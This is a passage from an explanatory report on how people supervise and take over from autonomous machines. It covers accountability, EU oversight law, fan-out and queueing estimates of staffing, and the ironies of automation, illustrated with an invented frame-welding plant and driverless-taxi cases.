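Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing another. Even an operator who fully understands a fault can only watch if they cannot send a command. If they can send commands but do not know why the vehicle stopped, they may drive it into whatever it had detected.

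People can work beside an autonomous machine if they can predict its limits, even when they don't know what it will do next. This matters because prediction looks like the hardest condition to meet, since companies buy autonomous equipment partly so that nobody has to work out each action in advance. An operator may not know which route a vehicle will take and still rely on it to stay in the marked lanes and stop for people. The Machinery Regulation takes this approach to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, roughly those that learn, by requiring that their control systems not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The approach works only if the limits hold. If a vehicle fails to stop for one person in a thousand, operators cannot safely turn their backs on it, even if they can predict nearly everything else it does.

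Designers can calculate in advance whether a supervisor will have enough time to intervene. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor at a screen has a stop button for each of ten vehicles, and that an alarm sounds two seconds before a vehicle would hit an obstacle. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle is 3 metres from the obstacle when the alarm sounds. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 1.1 metres to stop, so braking has to begin within 1.25 seconds of the alarm. The radio link takes a quarter of a second, which leaves one second for the supervisor to look up, find the right vehicle, recognise what is in front of it and press the button. A supervisor who was already watching that vehicle with a finger on the button might manage it. Any other supervisor would have no control over the collision, despite having the skill, the authority and a working button.

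At half the speed, with the alarm still sounding at 3 metres, the supervisor would have about 3.4 seconds instead of one. The supervisor's control over collisions therefore depends on whoever set the speed limit, who may be an engineer in another town.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask when a machine that nobody is operating still counts as under human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to civilian machines, including self-driving cars. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that was their own and that could have responded to good reasons for acting differently. In a work system, that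 process runs through software, sensors and people, so a person can be in control without operating the machine.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: its design makes it possible to trace the outcome of its operation back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. In the fuller version of this condition, that person also has to understand what the system can do and what their own moral part in it is.

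In the example of the supervisor with two seconds' warning, the relevant reason is that vehicles must not hit people, and the relevant fact is that somebody is in the aisle. A vehicle that recognises people and brakes by itself tracks both, so the supervisor's button makes little difference. If the vehicle mistakes a crouching worker for loose plastic, it does not track the fact. The supervisor is also part of the system and could compensate for the mistake, but only when one second is enough. If one second is enough in one case out of ten, the system fails the tracking condition in the other nine.

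Tracing depends on what people knew earlier. The supervisor may understand the danger very well but has no chance to act, so it would be odd to trace the collision back to them. It could trace back to the engineer who set the alarm at two seconds, or to the manager who approved the setting, provided they knew how long people take to react. The plant then meets the tracing condition even though the vehicle still hits the worker. If the engineer kept the supplier's default and the manager never asked about it, perhaps nobody in the chain had the necessary understanding, and the plant also fails the tracing condition.

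Both conditions leave gaps. The "at least one human" requirement is weak, since a single engineer at the supplier's head office could meet it for the whole plant. The tracking condition refers to the reasons of people who design and deploy the system, and the packer in the aisle usually does neither. Reasons may also conflict. A manager may want the vehicles to keep moving at the change of shift so that a hospital gets its bed frames on time, while the packers want them to wait until the aisle is clear. Someone has to judge which reason is relevant, with little guidance from the definition.

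### Matching accountability to control

A different line of work, by Grote and several co-authors, starts from the people whom a company expects to answer for results. Its central idea is that nobody should have to answer for what they cannot control. Set out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. It is fair to hold people accountable for an outcome only if they could control it.
2. They could control it only if they could understand, predict and influence what led to it, and had the time, skill and authority to do so.
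3. In some work systems, operators lack at least one of these for some outcomes, such as a collision two seconds after an alarm.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold the operators accountable for those outcomes.
5. Someone should be accountable for them, because otherwise nobody has much reason to prevent the next one.
6. The company should therefore either give operators the means of control they lack, or make someone accountable who already has them.

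The first premise is the easiest to challenge, because almost everyone blames a driver who falls asleep and crashes, even though the driver has no control at the moment of the crash. A small change answers this objection. The driver had control earlier and chose to keep driving, so the premise should cover people who could control the outcome or who chose to give up control.

Compensation is a more serious problem for the first step. The law often makes an employer pay for damage it could not have prevented, and few people find this outrageous. *Designing Controllable Accountabilities of Future Internet of Things Applications* (Boos and Grote, 2012) offers a way to deal with this problem. It distinguishes three dimensions of accountability, visibility, responsibility and liability, and holds that each affects the need for control differently. At the plant, the vehicle's log makes the supervisor's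 reaction visible, the job description makes the supervisor responsible for safe traffic, and the company is liable for injuries. The company can insure itself and earns money from the vehicles, so it is fair to make it pay even for an accident nobody could have prevented, but it would be unfair to dismiss the supervisor for the same accident. The first step therefore seems right about blame and discipline but wrong about compensation.

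Sensors and tags make people's actions more visible, whether or not they give anyone more control. Boos and Grote expect such technology to improve accountability in some cases and cause disturbances in others. For example, a log might show that a supervisor pressed the stop button 0.4 seconds too late. A manager reading it would see a late reaction, but would have to do the braking calculation to find out that almost anyone would have been late.

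The third step is a matter of degree, but a disciplinary hearing usually has to answer yes or no. With 3.4 seconds, an alert supervisor would prevent some collisions but not others, and it is hard to say when "could not control it" becomes "should have done better".

Boos and Grote also propose a method. Designers describe the future work process as a network of events and actors, and compare what each person will have to answer for with what that person will be able to control. They do this before anyone installs the technology. A much simplified version for the plant might look like this:

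| Outcome | Who has to answer for it | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| A rush order leaves late because nobody gave it priority | The operator who approved the plan | The same operator |
| Frames arrive late because vehicles keep getting stuck in one aisle | The operators on shift | The technician and the supplier, who can change the routes |
| A vehicle hits a worker two seconds after an alarm | The supervisor on duty | The engineers who set the speed and the sensors; the managers who chose the aisle |

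Accountability for the rush order already matches control over it. The plant could make the two match for the stuck vehicles by letting the operators change the route settings. Giving the operators more authority would not help with the collision, so the plant has to slow the vehicles down, keep them out of the aisle, or hold the engineers and managers accountable for the collision.

Boos and Grote tried the method on one case, a planned system for checking whether products are genuine. The case is evidence that designers can make such a comparison early, while the design is still easy to change. Because the system was not yet in use, the case provides no evidence on whether companies that make the comparison have fewer accidents or fairer disciplinary hearings.

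In step six, the company can either remove unfair blame from the operators or give them more control. Removing blame is often cheaper, since the company can rewrite the job description so that operators answer for nothing. This protects them from reprimands but leaves them with even less of a job. Where the missing means of control costs little, as with the route settings, giving it to the operators seems clearly better, also because they are the first to see that an aisle is blocked.

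### Blame falling on operators

When companies do not match accountability to control, the person closest to the machine may take the blame for a failure they had limited control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the companies behind it.

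Elish bases the idea on several famous accidents and the media coverage of them. One is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the signal to close it had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut and misjudged the state of the reactor. They had the controls, the authority and, for a good while, the time to act, but they did not understand what the plant was doing, largely because of how the light was wired.

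Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible for its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). There is a case for this rule, because pilots train for years, can take over the aircraft at any moment and may refuse to fly it, so they have much of the authority that should go with the responsibility. A warehouse employee who has had a morning's training and watches ten vehicles has very little of that authority. A company that applied the airline rule in a warehouse would therefore make employees responsible for the vehicles without giving them most of the authority that pilots have.

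Another of Elish's cases, the 2018 accident with an Uber test car in Arizona, is less clear-cut. The car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and named this as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers, and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The driver therefore had some control and gave it up, much like the driver who falls asleep. Although the driver was partly at fault, the case supports Elish because the consequences fell so unequally.

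Elish's method cannot establish how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere, because it relies on famous accidents and would miss a warehouse collision that ends in a written warning. But she identifies a plausible cause of the misplaced blame. Companies promise to keep a "human in the loop" who can always overrule the machine, and anyone who believes the promise will ask why the human did not. The University of Miami's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* explains that in practice control is spread over several people and machines.

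One reply is that responsibility can move to the designers and managers who choose the warning time, the speed and the number of people on shift. They have months to think about these choices, while the supervisor has only a second to respond. This is step six of the argument about accountability. It also fits the tracing condition, which a designer or manager can meet as well as a supervisor can.

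Moving responsibility upwards is difficult, partly because several parties share control of the machine. One company makes the sensor, another makes the vehicle, a third installs the fleet, and a manager decides where it drives. Each can blame the others. Managers may also understand the machine less well than the operators do, particularly if they relied on the supplier's claims when they bought it. The condition of understanding applies to managers too, so a company that makes a manager accountable for the vehicles must make sure the manager learns what the vehicles can and cannot do.

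A supervisor accused of reacting late may also have difficulty proving what the vehicle detected and when. The Machinery Regulation provides for software-based safety systems in autonomous machines to record data on their safety-related decisions, and for the data to remain available for a year. But the data serve only to show that the machine conforms to the rules when a national authority asks. The provision does not entitle the supervisor to see them.

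### European law in late 2026

EU lawmakers have written two definitions of what a person overseeing an autonomous machine must be able to do, but as of early December 2026 neither applies yet to a vehicle in a factory. The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies, and it assumes that a mobile machine has a driver responsible for its movement.

The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Machines already lawfully on the market by then may stay there. If the frame-welding plant ordered its vehicles now for delivery in six months, the new rules would cover them.

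The regulation introduces a *supervisor*, the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, while a driver is responsible for the machine's movement. This is a product safety rule and does not settle who is at fault after an accident, but it describes the supervisor's duty more realistically than the directive could. The supervisor uses a *supervisory function*, a form of non-permanent remote surveillance, to receive information or alerts and give the machine limited orders.

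The supervisory function may let the supervisor only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are operational. The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and must receive an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation occurs or is about to occur. The machine must not be able to run unless the function is active.

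Legal supervision is narrower than what engineers call supervisory control, which includes setting goals for the machine. An operator needs another part of the system to change a vehicle's priorities, because the supervisory function does not cover this. That function can also be active while the supervisor is looking elsewhere. Manufacturers cannot solve this by telling the supervisor to watch the screen constantly, because they have to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

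Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to override its output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it safely.

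| | Supervisory function (Machinery Regulation) | Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Autonomous mobile machinery | High-risk AI systems |
| Understanding | A view of the machine's operation, movement and position | The system's abilities, limits and output |
| Prediction | Alerts about dangers that are present or about to occur | Knowledge of limits and signs of abnormal behaviour |
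| Influence | Start, stop, move to safety | Override, decline to use, stop |
| Minimum time to react | None | None |

Both definitions include stopping the machine. Article 14 also gives the person overseeing the machine a say in whether to use it, at least case by case. Neither definition gives that person a right to set the machine's goals.

The Machinery Regulation sets no minimum warning time for supervisors, but it does not let a manufacturer rely on a supervisor to brake for people. A driverless machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or detect people and obstacles itself, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its control system must perform the safety functions even while carrying out a supervisor's order. These rules deal with safety, however. Where only lost output is at stake, a company could still give a supervisor two seconds'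 warning and then reprimand them for failing to prevent the loss.

Article 14 was also going to apply to machinery. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and removed machinery from their direct scope. The law firm Cooley attributes the postponement mainly to a lack of technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. The change for machinery is meant to spare manufacturers from having to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

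| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the supervisory function |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Article 14 for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as systems for employment decisions |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Article 14 for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
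| By 2 August 2028 | Matching requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

The European Commission has to write those matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. They will cover AI that affects safety, such as software that recognises people in front of a vehicle. Software that only plans efficient routes should fall outside them, because under the Omnibus, AI used purely to optimise performance or automate work does not serve a safety function. Oddly, Article 14 would never apply directly to the software that drives the plant's vehicles, although from December 2027 it would apply directly to any AI the company used to rate its operators' performance.

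The Commission's list also omits a duty that matters for real control. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty is still in the consolidated text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. The requirements that the Commission has to carry over to machinery include Article 14, so manufacturers will have to build machines that people can oversee, but they leave out Article 26. Other EU law obliges employers to train the people who use work equipment, but that duty does not cover authority. Under these provisions, a plant could buy a fully compliant vehicle and still require the person supervising it to phone the shift leader before stopping it, except in an emergency.

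## How many machines one person can supervise

EU product law does not limit how many autonomous machines one person may supervise, so the company that uses them has to choose a number. Supervisors with too many machines lack the time they need for real control of each one, while those with too few sit in front of a screen with almost nothing to do. The usual estimate starts from how long a machine runs without help and how long the help takes, both of which depend on how the company organises supervision.

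### Remote operation centres

In a remote operation centre, people supervise machines that work elsewhere. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports that the mining company Rio Tinto monitors its driverless trucks from a control room in Perth. The Australian miner Fortescue coordinates trucks, ore processing plants, trains, a port and energy systems from a single centre. Controllers in such centres direct traffic throughout the shift. Hancock Iron Ore's job advertisement *Mine Controller* describes the work as coordinating and optimising the movement of autonomous equipment in the pit.

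Driverless taxi and lorry companies mostly organise supervision around vehicles' requests for help. Seven of them described their methods in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. At the taxi developer Motional, a vehicle that meets an unusual situation, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops safely and sends an agent information about its surroundings and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, and the vehicle's software follows the agent's choice only if the way is clear at that moment. In 2022 about 90% of these exchanges concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but the share fell to about 6% after Motional improved the software.

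The lorry developer Aurora (2026) gives an unusual road closure as a typical reason for a lorry to call the centre. If nobody there answers, the lorry is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway.

At Waymo, the largest of the taxi companies in the inquiry, software passes each vehicle's request to an available agent certified for that type of task. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Most exchanges last seconds, and the agent then returns to a common pool. The vehicle usually resolves its own question before the agent replies. Collisions go to a senior team, which talks to the police and the passenger and arranges towing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that agents do not watch the vehicles continuously. Zoox, by contrast, says its staff monitor the fleet as well as answer requests.

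All seven companies say that their vehicles will not follow dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a counterexample from US accident investigators, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

Some problems need a person on site. Motional sends nearby field staff when an agent cannot resolve a stop. Tesla lets its agents drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, partly to avoid waiting for someone to arrive. At the frame-welding plant, a supervisor in a control room would have to tell an operator which vehicle had stopped, where, and whether it might start moving again. The operator would have to report that the pallet was gone and everyone was clear before the supervisor restarted the vehicle. Each would know only part of the situation, a problem called distributed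 situation awareness. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) lists it among the hazards of mining automation, along with failures of the communication link.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the *fan-out*. Let NT, or neglect time, be the time a machine runs acceptably without attention, and IT, or interaction time, the attention it then needs. One full cycle lasts NT + IT, and each machine takes up IT of the supervisor's time in every cycle. The supervisor can therefore fit in

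fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose that the plant supervises its vehicles from a screen, and that a vehicle sends a camera image every nine minutes on average because it cannot identify an object. The supervisor needs one minute to answer. The fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10, exactly the size of the fleet. (The hourly stops that someone has to clear on foot are extra work and do not enter this calculation.)

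In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive a formula of the same form from a robot's attention demand, the share of time it occupies its user. This share is IT/(IT + NT), or 10% for a vehicle at the plant, and the fan-out is one divided by it. They prefer the term *interaction effort* to interaction time because nobody can observe exactly when a user is thinking about a robot.

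The "+ 1" counts the machine that is receiving attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time, and allow for robots that keep working while someone instructs them, as a car moves while its driver steers. A vehicle that stands still until the supervisor answers is active for only nine minutes per cycle, so their formula gives nine. The two results are compatible because one person looks after ten vehicles, nine of which are moving.

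Neglect time is hard to measure accurately. Olsen and Wood first placed a simulated robot at a random location, gave it a goal and timed how long it made progress, but the resulting times were far too long. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, and often set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. A supplier that measures neglect time on an empty test track will probably overestimate it too.

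Extra machines may also be useless even when the supervisor has time for them. Olsen and Goodrich note that robots can run out of work or get in each other's way. If a dispatch bay can take only six vehicles, ten will deliver no more than six would. False alarms further reduce the number of machines one person can supervise, and Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise the standard measure for ignoring them. If every vehicle at the plant also raised one false alarm per cycle that took the supervisor 15 seconds to dismiss, the fan-out would drop from 10 to 8.2.

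### Why vehicles wait

A supervisor can look after ten vehicles without delay only if the vehicles send their requests exactly one minute apart, but real requests bunch together. A *finite-source queue*, a standard model for a fixed group of machines that share a repairer, describes the resulting delays. It is called "finite-source" because a vehicle that is already waiting cannot send another request.

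Suppose that running times and answering times vary at random around their averages of nine minutes and one minute (in mathematical terms, both follow exponential distributions), and that the supervisor answers requests in order. With ten vehicles, the probability that none needs attention is

P₀ = 1 / (1 + 10/9 + 10·9/9² + 10·9·8/9³ + … + 10!/9¹⁰) = 0.168.

The supervisor is busy for the rest of the time, about 83% of the shift, and completes 0.83 requests per minute. Each of the ten vehicles therefore gets its turn every 10/0.83 = 12 minutes. Nine of these minutes are running time and one is attention, so the remaining two are waiting. The same calculation for other fleet sizes gives:

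| Vehicles | Supervisor busy | Average wait per request | Vehicles moving, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 minutes | 5.7 |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 minutes | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 12 | 92% | 3.1 minutes | 8.3 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

The supervisor is always busy only if another vehicle is already waiting whenever one sets off. A manager who adds vehicles until the supervisor is never idle therefore makes vehicles queue. In the table, increasing the fleet from ten to fifteen adds only 1.3 moving vehicles.

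If two supervisors share 20 vehicles and either can answer any request, the average wait falls from 2.0 to 1.4 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. This is a good reason for large operators to pool supervisors, apart from easier scheduling.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the formula itself:

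fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Wait time (WT) includes both the time a machine waits because the supervisor is busy with another one and the time it waits because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. With the two-minute queue from the table, the plant's fan-out falls to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

That figure is too pessimistic because it uses the wait that arises with ten vehicles. With four, the average wait is only about 20 seconds, which would give a fan-out of 7.6. The calculated fan-out matches the number of vehicles at roughly six. Even then, the formula counts time in the queue as time that takes up the supervisor's attention, although the supervisor is helping another vehicle during that time. The formula is better suited to unnoticed problems, when nobody is dealing with the stopped machine. Cummings and Mitchell present their version only as a conservative upper limit on how many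 vehicles someone can control, not as a prediction.

### Experiments with drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on 12 people, mostly students and military personnel, nine of whom had some experience as pilots. Each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required a new plan and the other had 13. The participants also answered questions from a simulated commander. The researchers gave each group of three people a different level of support:

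- a table of the schedule
- a graphical timeline
- a timeline with warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

The recorded waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. For example, operators forgot to release drones from holding patterns or allowed them to fly into danger zones. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% with the most automated version of the support and by up to 67% with the others.

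Participants who received the suggestions about busy periods kept trying to perfect the future schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing now. In the harder session, their drones waited significantly longer in the queue than those of participants who had the plain timeline or the most automated version. A supplier might easily advertise such suggestions as a way to reduce workload.

The percentages are rough because each version had only three people, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from them. But the gap between 35 and 264 seconds is large enough to suggest that a queueing model leaves out most of the problem when machines do not reliably signal that they need help. In the plant example, vehicles send a request when they need help, so the supervisor has less to overlook, although a vehicle that keeps driving slowly down the wrong aisle sends no request.

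In earlier simulations reviewed by Cummings and Mitchell, people could control one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on the level of automation. In several studies, performance dropped markedly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. By that threshold, the plant's supervisor should have seven vehicles, since eight would keep them busy for 71% of the time. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out to predict failures of supervision in real time. This is more useful to a centre than one fixed number, because a supervisor whose average workload is comfortable can still be overloaded for ten minutes.

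Nearly all the evidence on how many machines one person can supervise comes from simulations. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited application to real workplaces. A participant who supervises four drones for half an hour, with a prize for the best score, works under very different conditions from a controller on duty at four in the morning.

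### Staffing ratios in 2026

Public ratios for driverless taxis are much higher than the numbers in the experiments:

- Waymo reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent.
- The Chinese company Pony.ai went from 20 vehicles per remote safety worker to 30, according to 虎嗅网's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026).
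- Chinese regulators long required about one remote worker for every three vehicles, but have since relaxed the rule, the website Human Progress reports.

These figures do not measure how many vehicles one person can handle well. Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include any that are charging or parked, and its 70 agents include the senior team that handles collisions. Separate staff help passengers. Waymo withheld its actual operator-to-vehicle ratios from Senator Markey as confidential. 虎嗅网 presents Pony.ai's change as one way the company got each vehicle to break even in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, so it is mainly a cost figure.

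The formula does set a minimum time that each vehicle must run without help. If one agent really covered 43 vehicles on the road, that minimum would be 42 times as long as the agent takes to help one vehicle. If each request took 30 seconds, vehicles would have to run for at least 21 minutes between requests, and longer to avoid queuing for help. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because all seven refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene. May Mobility, one of the seven, argued that such figures change quickly and are not comparable between companies. Even if that is true, a regulator could use them to see whether one company's staffing keeps pace with its fleet.

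A mine cannot copy the taxi ratios either. A taxi agent answers a brief question and moves on, while a mine controller also plans the movement of trucks that share roads and loading points.

### When many machines need help at once

Both the fan-out formula and the queue assume that machines need help independently of each other. That assumption fails when a single event causes many machines to need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

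This worked for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual number, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself; after the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals by an unknown amount.

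Agents who could easily handle a normal day became the bottleneck when the same uncertainty affected hundreds of cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in confirmation requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that each car needs less confirmation. Both changes reduce the number of requests without adding agents.

The same thing can happen on a small scale at the plant. Suppose low sun through an open gate interferes with all ten vehicles, so each runs for three minutes between requests instead of nine. The fan-out drops to four. In the queueing model, the average wait rises from two minutes to six, and only three vehicles are moving at any time.

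### Regaining an understanding of the situation

Olsen and Wood break interaction time into four activities: checking the robots and choosing one, recalling or working out what it was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. More robots take longer to check, and more varied situations take longer to understand. Interaction time therefore grows with fleet size, although it is a constant in the formula.

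If the plant's supervisor needs an extra 30 seconds to work out where a vehicle was going and why it stopped, the fan-out falls from ten to seven. With ten vehicles, the average wait in the queue rises from 2.0 to 5.2 minutes, and the supervisor is busy 96% of the time.

Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because their software recorded when a participant selected a drone but not when the participant understood its situation. A common pool may lengthen this time, because the agent who gets a request has often not dealt with that vehicle before. The arrangement suits short questions that a camera image can answer much better than questions that depend on what happened in an aisle ten minutes ago.

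### Fatigue and underload

A person may not be able to supervise as many machines at the end of a night shift as in the middle of the morning. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. They have to leave their workstations during breaks and can report fatigue without penalty. Hancock's controllers also work 12-hour shifts, including nights, for seven days followed by seven days off. May Mobility's shifts are under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. The companies do not say how well any of these rules keep people alert, and a break policy is of little use unless someone is free to take over the queue.

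Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation through boredom as well as overload. If the plant's vehicles improved and each needed help only every four hours, the formula would give a fan-out of 241, but the plant would still have ten vehicles, and the supervisor would get a call about every 24 minutes. The estimate does not reflect that this is a poor job, or that the supervisor may be slow to notice a call.

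The international standard ISO 10075-2 covers both mental overload and underload, and its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, includes work with robots and "intelligent autonomous systems". Designers are to prevent both problems through the design of tasks, equipment, workplaces and working conditions, including social and organisational factors. The standard does not cover selection or training, so it offers no support for trying to fix a dull or frantic job by hiring different people. It also does not cover how to measure mental workload, so a plant that follows it still has to find out for itself whether seven vehicles are too many or too few.

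### Staffing for the peak

A company that staffs for average demand needs enough people to answer the usual number of requests. If it staffs for the peak, it first decides how long a machine may wait in the worst situation it can reasonably expect, then works out how many people that requires. Suppose a network fault stops all ten vehicles at the plant at once, and each needs a minute of attention. The last vehicle waits nine minutes if there is one supervisor and four if there are two.

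A second supervisor would cost €320 per shift at the plant's wage of €40 an hour. On an ordinary day, the average wait would fall from two minutes to 12 seconds, and 8.8 vehicles would be moving instead of 7.5. The alternative is to keep one supervisor and add five vehicles, for a total of 15, which would keep as many moving.

Each of the two supervisors would be busy with requests only 49% of the time. They could use the rest for work they can drop at once, such as finding out why the vehicles keep stopping in the same aisle. If this lengthens the average run from nine minutes to 12, the fan-out rises from ten to 13. Without such work, two people watching one quiet screen would be underloaded, and a manager could see their spare time as waste.

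Companies can also reduce each person's peak workload. Zoox tracks how busy its agents are and, when necessary, brings in more staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. The plant could park three vehicles while the sun is low. It could also train its four operators to answer requests, so that five people share the queue after a network fault and no vehicle waits longer than a minute. Sharing the queue fails if the same fault stops the robot cells, because the operators will be busy there.

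## Taking over when the machine fails

When one fault stops both the vehicles and the robot cells, the people on shift have to run by hand a process that software normally runs. Such a takeover has five steps: noticing that something is wrong, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and handing control back to the machine.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the dispatching software at the frame-welding plant freezes. The vehicles finish their current trips and stop, and each robot cell has parts for another 12 minutes. Without an alarm, an operator takes four minutes to notice that nothing is moving. Working out where the vehicles are and which cell will run short takes five minutes, choosing the first load takes one, and delivering it takes four, so the cells stand idle for two minutes. An alarm would save the first four minutes and keep the cells running. But an operator who has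 not dispatched by hand for a year might need ten minutes instead of six to understand the situation and choose a load, and then the cells would stop even with the alarm.

| Step | What the work organisation can supply | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alarm, and someone free to respond to it | Attention, by giving a person hours of an unchanging screen |
| Understand | Regular contact with the plan and the aisles | Background knowledge, by calling people only for exceptions |
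| Decide | Authority to change priorities | Time, by making people ask the shift leader first |
| Act | Manual controls and recent practice | Access, through a contract that reserves manual mode for the technician |
| Hand back | A rule about who restarts the machine, and after which checks | The chance to check, if the machine resumes by itself |

Handing control back to the software is easy to overlook because the trouble seems to be over. But the software's record of the plant went out of date while the operator was moving frames by hand. If the software resumes where it left off, it will send vehicles to collect frames that have already gone, perhaps through an aisle where someone is still working.

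### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why people struggle to take over from machines. A designer who follows the leftover rule gives operators only the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These tend to be the hardest, and automation has taken away the everyday work through which operators would have learned to do them.

Her argument begins with manual skill. An experienced operator in a chemical plant can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has watched a screen for years may be a novice again. After taking over, this person cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need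 more skill than on an average day.

Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

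Monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge argues from laboratory studies of vigilance that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed to detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes decisions faster than operators can check them, operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

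She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most training. Suppose the plant's dispatching software fails once every 60 shifts that a crew works, and the four operators take turns handling the failures. Each operator then takes over once every 240 shifts, or about once a year. If the supplier makes the software ten times as reliable, each operator takes over about once every ten years.

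Bainbridge bases her argument on a few studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and did not test the same operators before and after automation. Her argument also depends on failures being rare because, as she points out, operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience. With 75 vehicle stops per shift, people at the plant would remain very good at freeing vehicles if the company let them do it, but their dispatching skills would decline.

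### Recent evidence on skill loss

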